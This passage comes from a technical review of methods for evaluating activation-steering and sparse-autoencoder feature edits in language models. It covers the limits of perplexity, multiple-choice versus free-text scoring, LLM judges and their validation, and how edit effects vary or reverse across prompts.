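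Setting both a lower and an upper limit on perplexity helps only if the limits are sensible. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) averages the directions of several SAE features at each of several layers to reduce behaviours such as toxicity. It accepts results with a perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times the normal value. But perplexity can't fall below 1, so even text stuck in a perfect loop would pass the lower limit unless normal text had a perplexity above 100.

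On one set of toxic prompts, Saadatinia and colleagues' edit of Llama 3.1 8B gave a perplexity ratio of 0.51, and a competing method gave 0.34. They regard such results as fluent. The low ratios could come from plainer writing or from repetition, and repeating harmless words would also count as a reduction in toxicity. To tell which it was, one would have to read the texts or count repeated phrases.

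### Personas that broke down while the benchmarks held

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared perplexity with a judge's coherence ratings. They edited Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to amplify or suppress six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "loser". They generated 200 answers per persona and repeated this five times. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers' coherence from 0 to 100, and the researchers used the unedited model to calculate the answers' perplexity.

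Amplifying a persona made coherence collapse earlier and more steeply than suppressing one. In Qwen, however, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions. In Llama, it rose markedly when the edit amplified a persona, roughly in line with the loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues conclude that perplexity failed to predict the loss of quality, and the Qwen results support this more clearly. Perplexity and coherence may disagree partly because the judge's coherence score also penalised hallucinations, and a fluent but false answer need not have an unusual perplexity.

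They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For every persona except hallucination, the score fell by at most 0.5%, even at strengths where the free text had already broken down. This is probably because they edited only the answer tokens, and a short choice gives errors little time to build up. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at strengths too low for a problem to show in those scores.

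### From multiple choice to free text

Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to measure the target behaviour itself. Like perplexity on a single word, the result then depends on the probabilities at one point in the text. Raj uses the logits of the option that matches the behaviour, $z^+$, and of the opposite option, $z^-$, to compute

$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

The score is the matching option's share of the two options' combined probability, so it leaves out every other token. If the matching option has a probability of 0.2% and its opposite 0.1%, the score is 67%, even though the model would almost always write something else.

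Pres and colleagues give an example where the prompt's format changed the result. They edited Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept changes to itself, and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options, the model chose "yes". When they asked the same question without the options, it answered that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the two formats disagree.

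Pres and colleagues therefore propose scoring whole answers instead of option letters. For each of 50 open questions, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite. They then measured how the edit changed the likelihood of both answers. The myopia edit made the opposing answers less likely, as intended, but it also made the myopic answers slightly less likely. Scoring only the opposing answers would have made the edit look successful. The method still scores fixed answers, which Llama might never write itself.

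An effect may disappear for reasons other than the question format. Hao and colleagues built their edits from one set of multiple-choice questions and found that the edits worked on other questions from the same set. They then had another language model, DeepSeek R1, generate 540 new questions, some with two options and others open-ended. The edits had no clear effect on either kind. A failure on open-ended questions may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar subject matter. A researcher can check this by asking the same questions in both formats.

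Raj's study is the most thorough of the three comparisons because he fixed the edits before trying them in free text. It covers seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he chose the layer and then the strength that moved the two-choice score most, while limiting the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The results were strong by the standards of multiple-choice testing. Across 109 different edits, the average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

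For the free-text test, Raj allowed a loss of up to three percentage points on each benchmark. Each model answered 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours, once without an edit and once with an edit in each of the two directions. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers from 0 to 4 without information on which model or edit had produced them. The table gives the average ratings.

| Behaviour | Edit to reduce it | No edit | Edit to increase it |
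|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. The edit meant to increase refusal slightly lowered it, and both hallucination edits increased hallucination. Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ones, so small differences, such as that between 2.62 and 2.51, call for caution. Even so, the ratings show no sign of the steady control expected from the two-choice scores.

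Some free-text answers also reached the 4,096-token limit without ending, a failure that two-choice scoring cannot detect. This happened in 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, all from Llama 3.1. It affected 7 of that model's 24 prompts when the edit reduced refusal and 5 of 24 when it increased hallucination. Raj removed these sets before the judging, so the ratings in the table leave out the worst outputs.

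The benchmark limits did not protect all other abilities either. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which the model writes out its working, accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points. The sample was only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear for 14 of the 56 edits.

### Dense vectors and sparse concepts

Most of this evidence comes from *dense vectors*, directions that researchers compute from whole activations without an SAE. Pres, Izawa, Raj and Pletenev used differences between average activations, as did Hao in the Llama experiments. The French feature and the CircuitSteer edits came from SAEs, but CircuitSteer combines many features, so it doesn't test any one feature's label.

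The lesson about measurement also applies to sparse concepts because both kinds of direction change the residual stream in the same way, and perplexity depends only on the resulting token probabilities. If a model repeats itself in a loop and gives each token a probability of 95%, the perplexity is about 1.05, whatever caused the loop. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found such loops with SAE features, so they occur with sparse concepts too.

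The sizes and frequencies of the failures don't carry over in the same way. Raj's results give no estimate of how often an SAE feature labelled "refusal" would fail in free text. Because clamping changes activations by varying amounts, it could also make breakdown more or less common at a given average strength.

### What perplexity is still good for

Perplexity on ordinary text can detect severe damage to a model. A rise from 8 to 400 on Wikipedia articles clearly shows that an edit has disrupted the model, and measuring perplexity takes far less computing than generating and judging thousands of stories. Researchers can use it to discard extreme edit strengths early, but a normal value doesn't prove that the generated text is sound. Developers of models with a built-in concept layer also report perplexity to show that the model still predicts text well.

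Perplexity is also a useful measure of how large an edit is in practice. In Raj's study, the rise in log-perplexity on WikiText-2 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the edit's length relative to the residual stream. Comparing this rise with the rise from edits of the same length in random directions helps to show whether a feature is unusually disruptive.

Perplexity on text about a concept can support a label if the researcher also scores matched text without the concept. Hao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turner and colleagues edited GPT-2 with a vector derived from the word "worst". Perplexity fell on negative restaurant and shop reviews and rose on positive ones. General damage to the model would have raised both, so the opposite changes are evidence that the vector has the expected meaning.

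For new text, perplexity is most informative when the scoring model already shows the target behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and used edits to restore honesty or compassion. They then scored the answers with the unedited model under instructions to behave well, so a low cross-entropy meant that an answer resembled the desired kind. The layers and strengths with the lowest cross-entropy agreed with those that the judge's ratings favoured.

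The same approach could work for the feature labelled "the sea". The researcher would instruct the unedited model to write about the sea, then use it with that instruction to score the edited model's stories. Repetition would still need its own measure. Herbster and colleagues found that, in long conversations, their simplest honesty edit maintained coherence ratings but made the model repeat itself more than the other edits did.

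A report that includes perplexity should name the text and the scoring model, and state whether that model read the prompt. It should give the value for each output, or at least the spread, because an average can hide loops. A sharp fall in perplexity is a reason to read the text. For the sea stories, a report might say that perplexity under the unedited model, with the prompt included, was 1.2 times the normal value, that fewer than half of the four-word sequences were unique in 3% of stories, and that 61% of stories mentioned the sea, which is the only one of these figures that bears directly on the prediction.

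## Scoring the text an edited model writes

To report that 61% of edited stories mention the sea, a researcher needs a way to classify each story. A computer program can detect a few behaviours, such as the language of an answer or the tense of a verb. Most named concepts need a judge, either a language model or a person, to score the text against a written rubric. Programs and judges both make mistakes, and a single overall score may not show which part of a prediction failed.

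### Output language

Language is a convenient target because a small classifier can identify it and people rarely disagree about it. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that editing one SAE feature made a model write in the intended language in up to 90% of cases. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, also measured how such edits affect text quality.

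They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 sentences, each in the same six languages. For a target language $L$, they scored every feature by how much more active it was in $L$ than in the other five:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{L,i} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k \neq L} a_{k,i}\right)$$

Here $a_{k,i}$ is the feature's median activation over the tokens of sentence $i$ in language $k$. They kept the three highest-scoring features in each layer and added each feature's direction, multiplied by $s$, to the residual stream. They therefore set the strength $s$ using ordinary text, without any trial edits.

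The test prompt asked for a translation of an English sentence "into a target language" but didn't name the language, so the edit had to supply it. On average, 92% of the edited outputs were in the right language. The figure was about 97% when the prompt named the language, and about 25% with an older method that edits individual neurons.

The quality scores were much further apart. BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, averaged about 32 for prompting and 12 for the feature edits. Zwirner and colleagues read some outputs and found that most translations were correct, but the edited model kept writing after finishing the translation. The language check doesn't detect this extra text. Clumsy German also passes, such as a translation from the edited model that begins "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag" for "On Monday".

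The 92% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for new sentences, because Zwirner and colleagues reported the feature that did best on the translation task itself. They had three candidate features per layer, which gave between 78 and 126 for each language, depending on the model.

They then tested the three best features for each language on a different task, in which Llama read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. The table shows how often the answer was in the right language.

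| Target language | Feature edit | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% |
| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% |

Here the edit did at least as well as the prompt, and combining the two did best. Among answers in the right language, GPT-4 marked a similar share as correct for all three methods. Prompting may have done poorly partly because Zwirner and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions.

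Prompting can also score lower than a steering vector when the model has that training. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests language control with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. A classifier checks the language of each answer, and a judge rates its relevance. The overall score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either one is low. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompting scored 67.7, a difference-in-means vector 84.5 and an SAE method 42.3. The SAE method shifts many features at once, so its low score doesn't show that any single feature is mislabelled.

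The ranking also depends on the language. Prompting scored 68.7 for Maltese and 83.8 for Swahili, while the difference-in-means vector scored 15.6 and 49.8. The instruction to respond in English scored 7.1, compared with 82.3 for the Greek equivalent, which suggests a problem with the English prompt rather than with the model's English.

### Verb tense

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) edited verb tense and aspect (the difference between "has driven" and "is driving"). They computed a direction for each tense and aspect from labelled sentences, without an SAE, so their study is evidence about how to score edited text but not about feature labels.

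To check a result, they gave the finished text to the unedited model and used simple classifiers to read the tense and aspect from its activations. These classifiers were almost perfect on sentences with known answers. A separate program flagged *degenerate* outputs, meaning those that lacked a verb or were too repetitive. If $S$ is the set of outputs with the intended property, $D$ the set of degenerate ones and $N$ the total number, then

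$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{|S \setminus D|}{N}$$

So if 90 of 100 outputs are in the past tense but 10 of those 90 are repetitive, efficacy is 80%.

When the models could write any sentence they liked, efficacy for tense was 94% in Llama 3.1 8B and 96% in Qwen2.5 7B. For aspect, it was 66% and 51%. Efficacy was lower in tasks where the examples in the prompt called for a particular sentence, ranging from 18% to 73%. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths.

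An edit that scores 94% can still greatly change the content of the text. When asked for a single sentence, the unedited Llama wrote about the sun setting over the ocean, but with the present-tense edit it wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian. Two other prompts with the same edit also produced sentences beginning "I am a 25-year-old". Each of these sentences counts as a success because the verb is in the present tense and the text is fluent. Perplexity also rose only slightly in most settings. Klerings and colleagues found the problem by reading the outputs, then measured it with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. The similarity between edited and unedited outputs was 0.56 for free sentences, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 in the more constrained tasks.

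The timing of the edit also mattered. In one task, the model had to repeat "It is snowing." Pushing the model towards the past tense just before the verb produced "It was snowing." Pushing it throughout the answer produced a sentence that began "It was a day". Both outputs are in the past tense, but only the first otherwise repeats the sentence.

### Three scores for open-ended concepts

No simple program can decide whether a text contains dry humour or an allusion to chess. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge edits for such concepts. It covers 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from the automatic labels of SAE features.

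For each concept, they edited the model at 14 strengths while it answered ordinary requests. They chose the strength on one set of instructions and tested it on another, which avoids reporting the luckiest of 14 results. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions:

- Concept: does the answer include the concept in a natural way?
- Instruction: does it respond to the request?
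- Fluency: is it well-written English?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same rubric, edited a feature labelled "alcohol" and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

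After an edit to a "China" feature, a model asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide was rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The single 0 makes the overall score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1. This scoring suits someone who wants a useful assistant. It is less suitable for testing the label "China", because the edit did what the label suggests and only the concept rating reflects that.

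An unedited answer normally scores 0 as well, because it doesn't mention the concept. The overall score therefore can't distinguish an edit that did nothing from one that had the predicted effect but ruined the answer.

The table shows the average scores in AxBench, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Low-rank finetuning (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 |
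| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that between 8% and 17% of the answers had no zero on any of the three questions. For prompting, the same reasoning gives between 45% and 89%.

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing each concept's SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in labelled text. The new features detected the concepts better but did not improve the edited text, which fits the earlier evidence that what activates a feature can be a poor guide to what it does.

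### How much better labels help

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the SAE features had scored badly partly because their labels were poor. They replaced the automatic labels with tags from posts on 11 forums of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They compared the predictions with the real tags using

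$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicted the tag, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that are active throughout posts about the topic and inactive elsewhere.

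They discarded tags with too few posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. Then they edited these features in Gemma 2 9B and scored the model's answers with AxBench's rubric. On several forums, the features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. After adjusting the procedure on one layer and seven forums, they also tested it on a second layer and four other forums.

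Setting the strength for each feature probably explains little of the improvement, because the AxBench paper, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's account, also describes choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also scored 100 random features using the features' published automatic labels, and the results were close to AxBench's low scores. If poor tuning had been the main problem, these features should have improved too.

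Feature selection explains part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected features the old automatic labels, the edits still scored better than edits of random features. Selecting features by detection had not helped in AxBench, but AxBench needed a feature for each of its 500 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the tags and features for the clearest matches and drop any topic that had no good feature.

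The new labels also helped, but they made the task easier. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than many automatic labels and may be easier for a judge to apply. Prompting scored higher with the tags too. Easier labels can't explain the whole improvement, because the features' concept ratings rose almost to the level of prompting, after being clearly lower with the old labels.

Most of the original failure therefore seems to come from which features AxBench edited and how their labels described them. The results don't show exactly how much each cause contributed, because the new labels came with new features and new concepts. Editing still falls short of prompting, mostly in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe editing features as "controlled damage", and that damage makes the method less useful in a product.

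They also removed parts of their procedure to see which ones mattered. Dropping the output score made the results only slightly worse, so features chosen only by what they detect often had the effect their tag suggested. Using less sparse SAEs also made little difference, although Wang and colleagues had found that the link between interpretability and steering was clearest in the sparsest SAEs.

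These results show how well a label can work for carefully matched features in one model, but not how well a typical label works. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and could not steer the model well with the available SAEs.

### Auto Steer and prompting

Some tools choose the features for the user. Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a request such as "be funny" and generates examples that do and don't fit it. It finds SAE features that distinguish the two groups, optimises their activations and returns a set of edits. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the same request to the prompt.

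They used 14 requests and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each explanation fitted the request and how coherent it was, on scales from 1 to 5. In the table, accuracy is the share of correct answers.

| Model and measure | Neither | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
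| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, but it greatly reduced coherence and accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance between changing the behaviour and preserving coherence and accuracy. The prompt raised the behaviour rating by only 0.20 points in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one. An instruction that had no effect would also leave coherence and accuracy unchanged, so these averages are weak evidence that prompting controlled the behaviour.

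The averages also combine very different requests. Explanations of exam questions are already formal, so the judge rated them 4.9 out of 5 for being professional without any steering, which left almost no room for an effect. Their humour rating started at 1.0. With Auto Steer, the ratings for humour and similar requests typically rose to between 4 and 5, but in the smaller model the humour edit cut accuracy to 32% and coherence to 1.4. The judge was finding humour in barely coherent text, and may have been responding to isolated words or exclamations rather than to jokes.

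Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, and a weaker edit might have done less damage. They also didn't check the judge against human ratings. Because Auto Steer fits its edits to examples, the comparison measures how useful the tool is, not whether any feature's label predicts its effect.

### When the judge is wrong

Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the concept but got a concept rating of 0. With a feature labelled "ornitology" (sic), the model described Walt Disney as a small bird that grew up among finches and sparrows. With a feature labelled "training", it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth.

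Other cases are less clear. After an edit to a feature labelled "spain", the model wrote a program with a comment in Spanish, and the judge again gave 0 for the concept. Whether this is an error depends on whether the label means the country or anything Spanish. The judge can't determine which is meant, so the researcher has to specify it in the prediction.

If the judge wrongly gives a 0 on one of the three ratings, the harmonic mean is 0 regardless of the other two. If it wrongly gives 0 for the concept to one in ten answers that deserve an overall score of 1.5, the average falls by 0.15, nearly the entire average for SAE features in AxBench. Such errors can also change the ranking of methods if the judge makes them more often with one method than with another. The judge may make them more often with edits than with prompts, because edits tend to bring in a concept in stranger ways.

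To look for such a bias, Jørgensen and Hansen asked Danish bachelor students to rate some of the answers. The students were more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores, but the comparison showed no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured one method. The trial was small, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

### Checking a judge against people

A researcher can check a judge by having people rate a sample of the same texts.

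1. Draw answers at random from the unedited model, the feature's edit and the random edits, and shuffle them.
2. Have at least two people rate each answer with the judge's rubric. They should not know which edit produced it, what score the judge gave or what the other person said.
3. Compare the people with each other. If they often disagree, the rubric is too vague, and a better judge won't help.
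4. Compare the judge with the people, separately for edited and unedited text, because a judge that does well on normal prose may do badly on strange prose.
5. Ask the judge to score some answers for an unrelated concept. Any high ratings are probably false alarms.

Simple agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose people find the sea in 10 of 100 stories and the judge also finds it in 10, but they agree on only 5 of them. They also agree on the 85 stories that neither counted, so the total agreement is 90%, although the judge missed half of the sea stories. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

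$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

The judge's error rates can also correct the main result. Let $a$ be the share of real sea stories that the judge recognises and $b$ the share of other stories that it wrongly counts. Then

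$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - b}{a - b}$$

Suppose the judge counts 61% of the edited stories as sea stories, which is within the predicted range of 50% to 70%. If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 5%, the true share is about 75%, so the edit had a larger effect than predicted. The error rates are estimates from a limited sample, so the corrected share needs a wider confidence interval than the 61% figure.

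A stronger judge model may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini, which AxBench and the Auto Steer study used, but its error rates on edited text still need measuring. Narrower questions can also reduce errors. "Does the story mention the sea, a ship or a coast?" is less open to interpretation than "Does the story incorporate the concept of the sea?" A word search can then catch many of the judge's mistakes.

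### Losing to a prompt

In AxBench, prompting scored more than five times as high as steering with SAE features, so someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball has good reason to write a prompt. But the score measures how well the model's answers combine the concept with a good reply, not whether the effect of an edit can be predicted. If an edit is predicted to make 60% of stories about the sea and it does, the prediction is correct, even if the instruction "write about the sea" works every time.

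The comparison with prompting is also uneven, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, because developers trained these models to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly when a feature is held at several times its normal maximum. A successful prompt also doesn't show whether a feature's label is right, since it works without reference to the feature.

Prompting is still worth including in a test of an edit because it shows whether the test can detect the behaviour. If the model writes about the sea when instructed to and the judge recognises it, a low score for the edit can be attributed to the edit itself. If the prompted stories also score badly, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour on those prompts, or the judge may be unable to recognise it, so the edit's low score gives little evidence about the label.

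## Testing whether the effect holds across prompts

Even with a reliable judge, a result such as "61% of edited stories mention the sea" is an average over all the prompts. The edit might work moderately well on every prompt, or it might work nearly always on some and have no effect on the rest. It might even make sea stories rarer on a few. Predicting what the edit will do to a new prompt requires knowing which of these is the case.

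### An average that hides reversals

Suppose a researcher edits the feature labelled "the sea" on ten story openings, five from adventure stories and five from office stories. For each opening, the researcher records how the edit changes the next-word logit of "sea" minus that of "road".

| Openings | Change for each opening | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure stories | +6, +5, +5, +4, +4 | +4.8 |
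| Office stories | +2, −1, −1, −2, −2 | −0.8 |

The overall mean is +2, in the predicted direction, but the edit had the opposite effect on four of the ten openings. Adding more openings would make the mean more precise but would not make it show these reversals. With 1,000 openings in the same proportions, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 1.8 to 2.2, and the edit would still have the opposite effect on 40% of the openings.

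A report should therefore also give the share of prompts on which behaviour changed as predicted (60% here), the spread (a standard deviation of 3.2) and the mean for the worst group (−0.8, for office stories). The researcher should define the groups before the test, because with many small groups, at least one is likely to do badly by chance.

With generated text, some apparent reversals are only noise. Suppose an edit raises the share of sea stories from 30% to 50% on every prompt, and the researcher generates ten stories per prompt with the edit and ten without. On about 12% of the prompts, the edited model will write fewer sea stories than the unedited one by chance. The observed share of reversals is therefore evidence of real reversals only if it clearly exceeds 12%. Logit differences avoid this problem because the same prompt gives the same logits each time, but they describe only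 one token.

### Dense vectors that work backwards

The most detailed evidence on reversals comes from dense vectors rather than SAE features. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 40 datasets of two-choice questions. The datasets cover behaviours such as sycophancy and personality traits, and only one option in each question matches the behaviour.

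They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and recorded the logit of the matching option minus the logit of the other one. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the *steerability*. A negative slope means the edit has the opposite of its intended effect. Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions.

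Part of the variation between questions came from the letter of the matching option. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether that option was A or B, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet some vectors worked better when the matching option was A, and others when it was B. Some vectors had a similar bias between "yes" and "no". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. It is therefore useful to group multiple-choice questions by the letter of the matching option when looking for the worst group.

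Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were more steerable with the original prompts were usually more steerable with the changed ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, but on average the edits had less effect on the changed prompts. Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unedited model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback, since people often want an edit to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

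Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of the reversals in 36 such datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed the vectors from prompts written in seven ways. All seven gave a positive average effect, but about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but worked about equally well. The wording of these prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the reversals.

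The activations used to compute each vector were a better predictor. When the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions across pairs, the edit had a larger effect and fewer reversals. When the differences pointed in many directions, the vector described few of them well. Braun (2026) concludes in a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that vectors become unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) supports part of this account, reporting that the separation between activations with and without a behaviour correlates with steerability across several model families.

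### Stronger edits and free text

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts barely responded to dense vectors at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always shifted the logits, but the text was often incoherent or off topic.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in free text. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters with dense vectors for 150 concepts on 50 prompts, and generated 1.4 million answers at many steering strengths. A judge sorted the answers into those that lacked the concept, those that included it and answered the prompt coherently, and those that failed to answer coherently. The judge agreed well with human raters on a sample of 600 answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.83). The researchers excluded cases where the unedited answer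 already counted as a success.

Between 11% and 23% of the answers were successes, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates cover all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong, so a tuned edit would do better. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters had the lowest success rates, at 7% to 15%. Edits to some concepts worked over a wide range of strengths, while for others a small increase took the edit from too weak to too strong. The prompt also made a difference, though a smaller one, so a strength chosen for its average result can be too low for one prompt and too high for another.

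Some of these failures are predictable. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict on the whole answer by comparing the model's activations over the first few tokens with and without the edit. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier scored about 0.72 for difference-in-means vectors, where 1 is perfect. A researcher could use it to find prompts that need a different strength, but only after making the edit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to forecast, before any edit, which SAE features will have stable effects.

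Results can also differ between kinds of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), activation edits scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, the edits scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1, so an average over both kinds would hide how much the result depends on the behaviour.

### Removing one SAE feature in many contexts

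In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined how the effect of a single SAE feature varies between contexts. They ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits.

For each context $c$ in which feature $i$ is active, they run the rest of the model twice. One run starts from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and the other from the same reconstruction without the feature. The effect is the difference between the two sets of logits:

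$$\Delta^{(c)} = \text{logits}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\big) - \text{logits}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Both runs use the reconstruction, so its error can't explain the difference between them. The disadvantage is that the model runs on slightly inaccurate activations both times.

Each effect is a list of about 256,000 numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. The ablation always changes the residual stream in the same direction, $-\mathbf{d}_i$, but the later layers process that change together with the rest of the context, so the logits can change differently each time. Hoang and colleagues call the set of a feature's effects its *cloud*.

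To study the direction of the effects separately from their size, they scale each one to length one, giving vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_n$. They then average the cosines of all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbf{v}_a \cdot \mathbf{v}_b$$

$C$ is 1 if all the effects point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other. If five of ten effects point one way and five point exactly the opposite way, $C$ is −0.11, even though all ten lie on one line. Because a low value can have several causes, further tests check for other shapes. The table lists the main classes.

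| Class | Shape of the cloud | Consequence for an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | $C$ is at least 0.80 | Similar logit changes in every context |
| Axis | Nearly all effects lie on one line, with at least 15% on each side | The effect reverses in some contexts |
| Mixture | Two to four tight clusters | The effect depends on the kind of context |
| Low-dimensional | A few directions explain most of the effects, or most of their variation around the average | The effect varies within limits |
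| Diffuse | The effects spread over many directions | One context is a poor guide to the next |

Some clouds fit none of these classes. Hoang and colleagues don't classify a feature with fewer than eight usable effects.

### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape of the cloud to depend on what a feature does. They call a feature *value-like* if it is tied to fixed information, such as Paris being in France, and *pointer-like* if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. The word to copy may be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so removing a pointer-like feature should affect different logits in each.

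They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs: a standard ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. Each had about 65,000 features and was trained on the residual stream after layer 12. For value-like features, they used those that a trained mask selected for changing a city's country in RAVEL. After removing features with too few usable effects, they had 7,715 from the ReLU SAE, 1,167 from the TopK SAE and 1,750 from the Matryoshka SAE.

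The pointer-like features came from four tasks that the model has to solve using the prompt:

- repeating the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt
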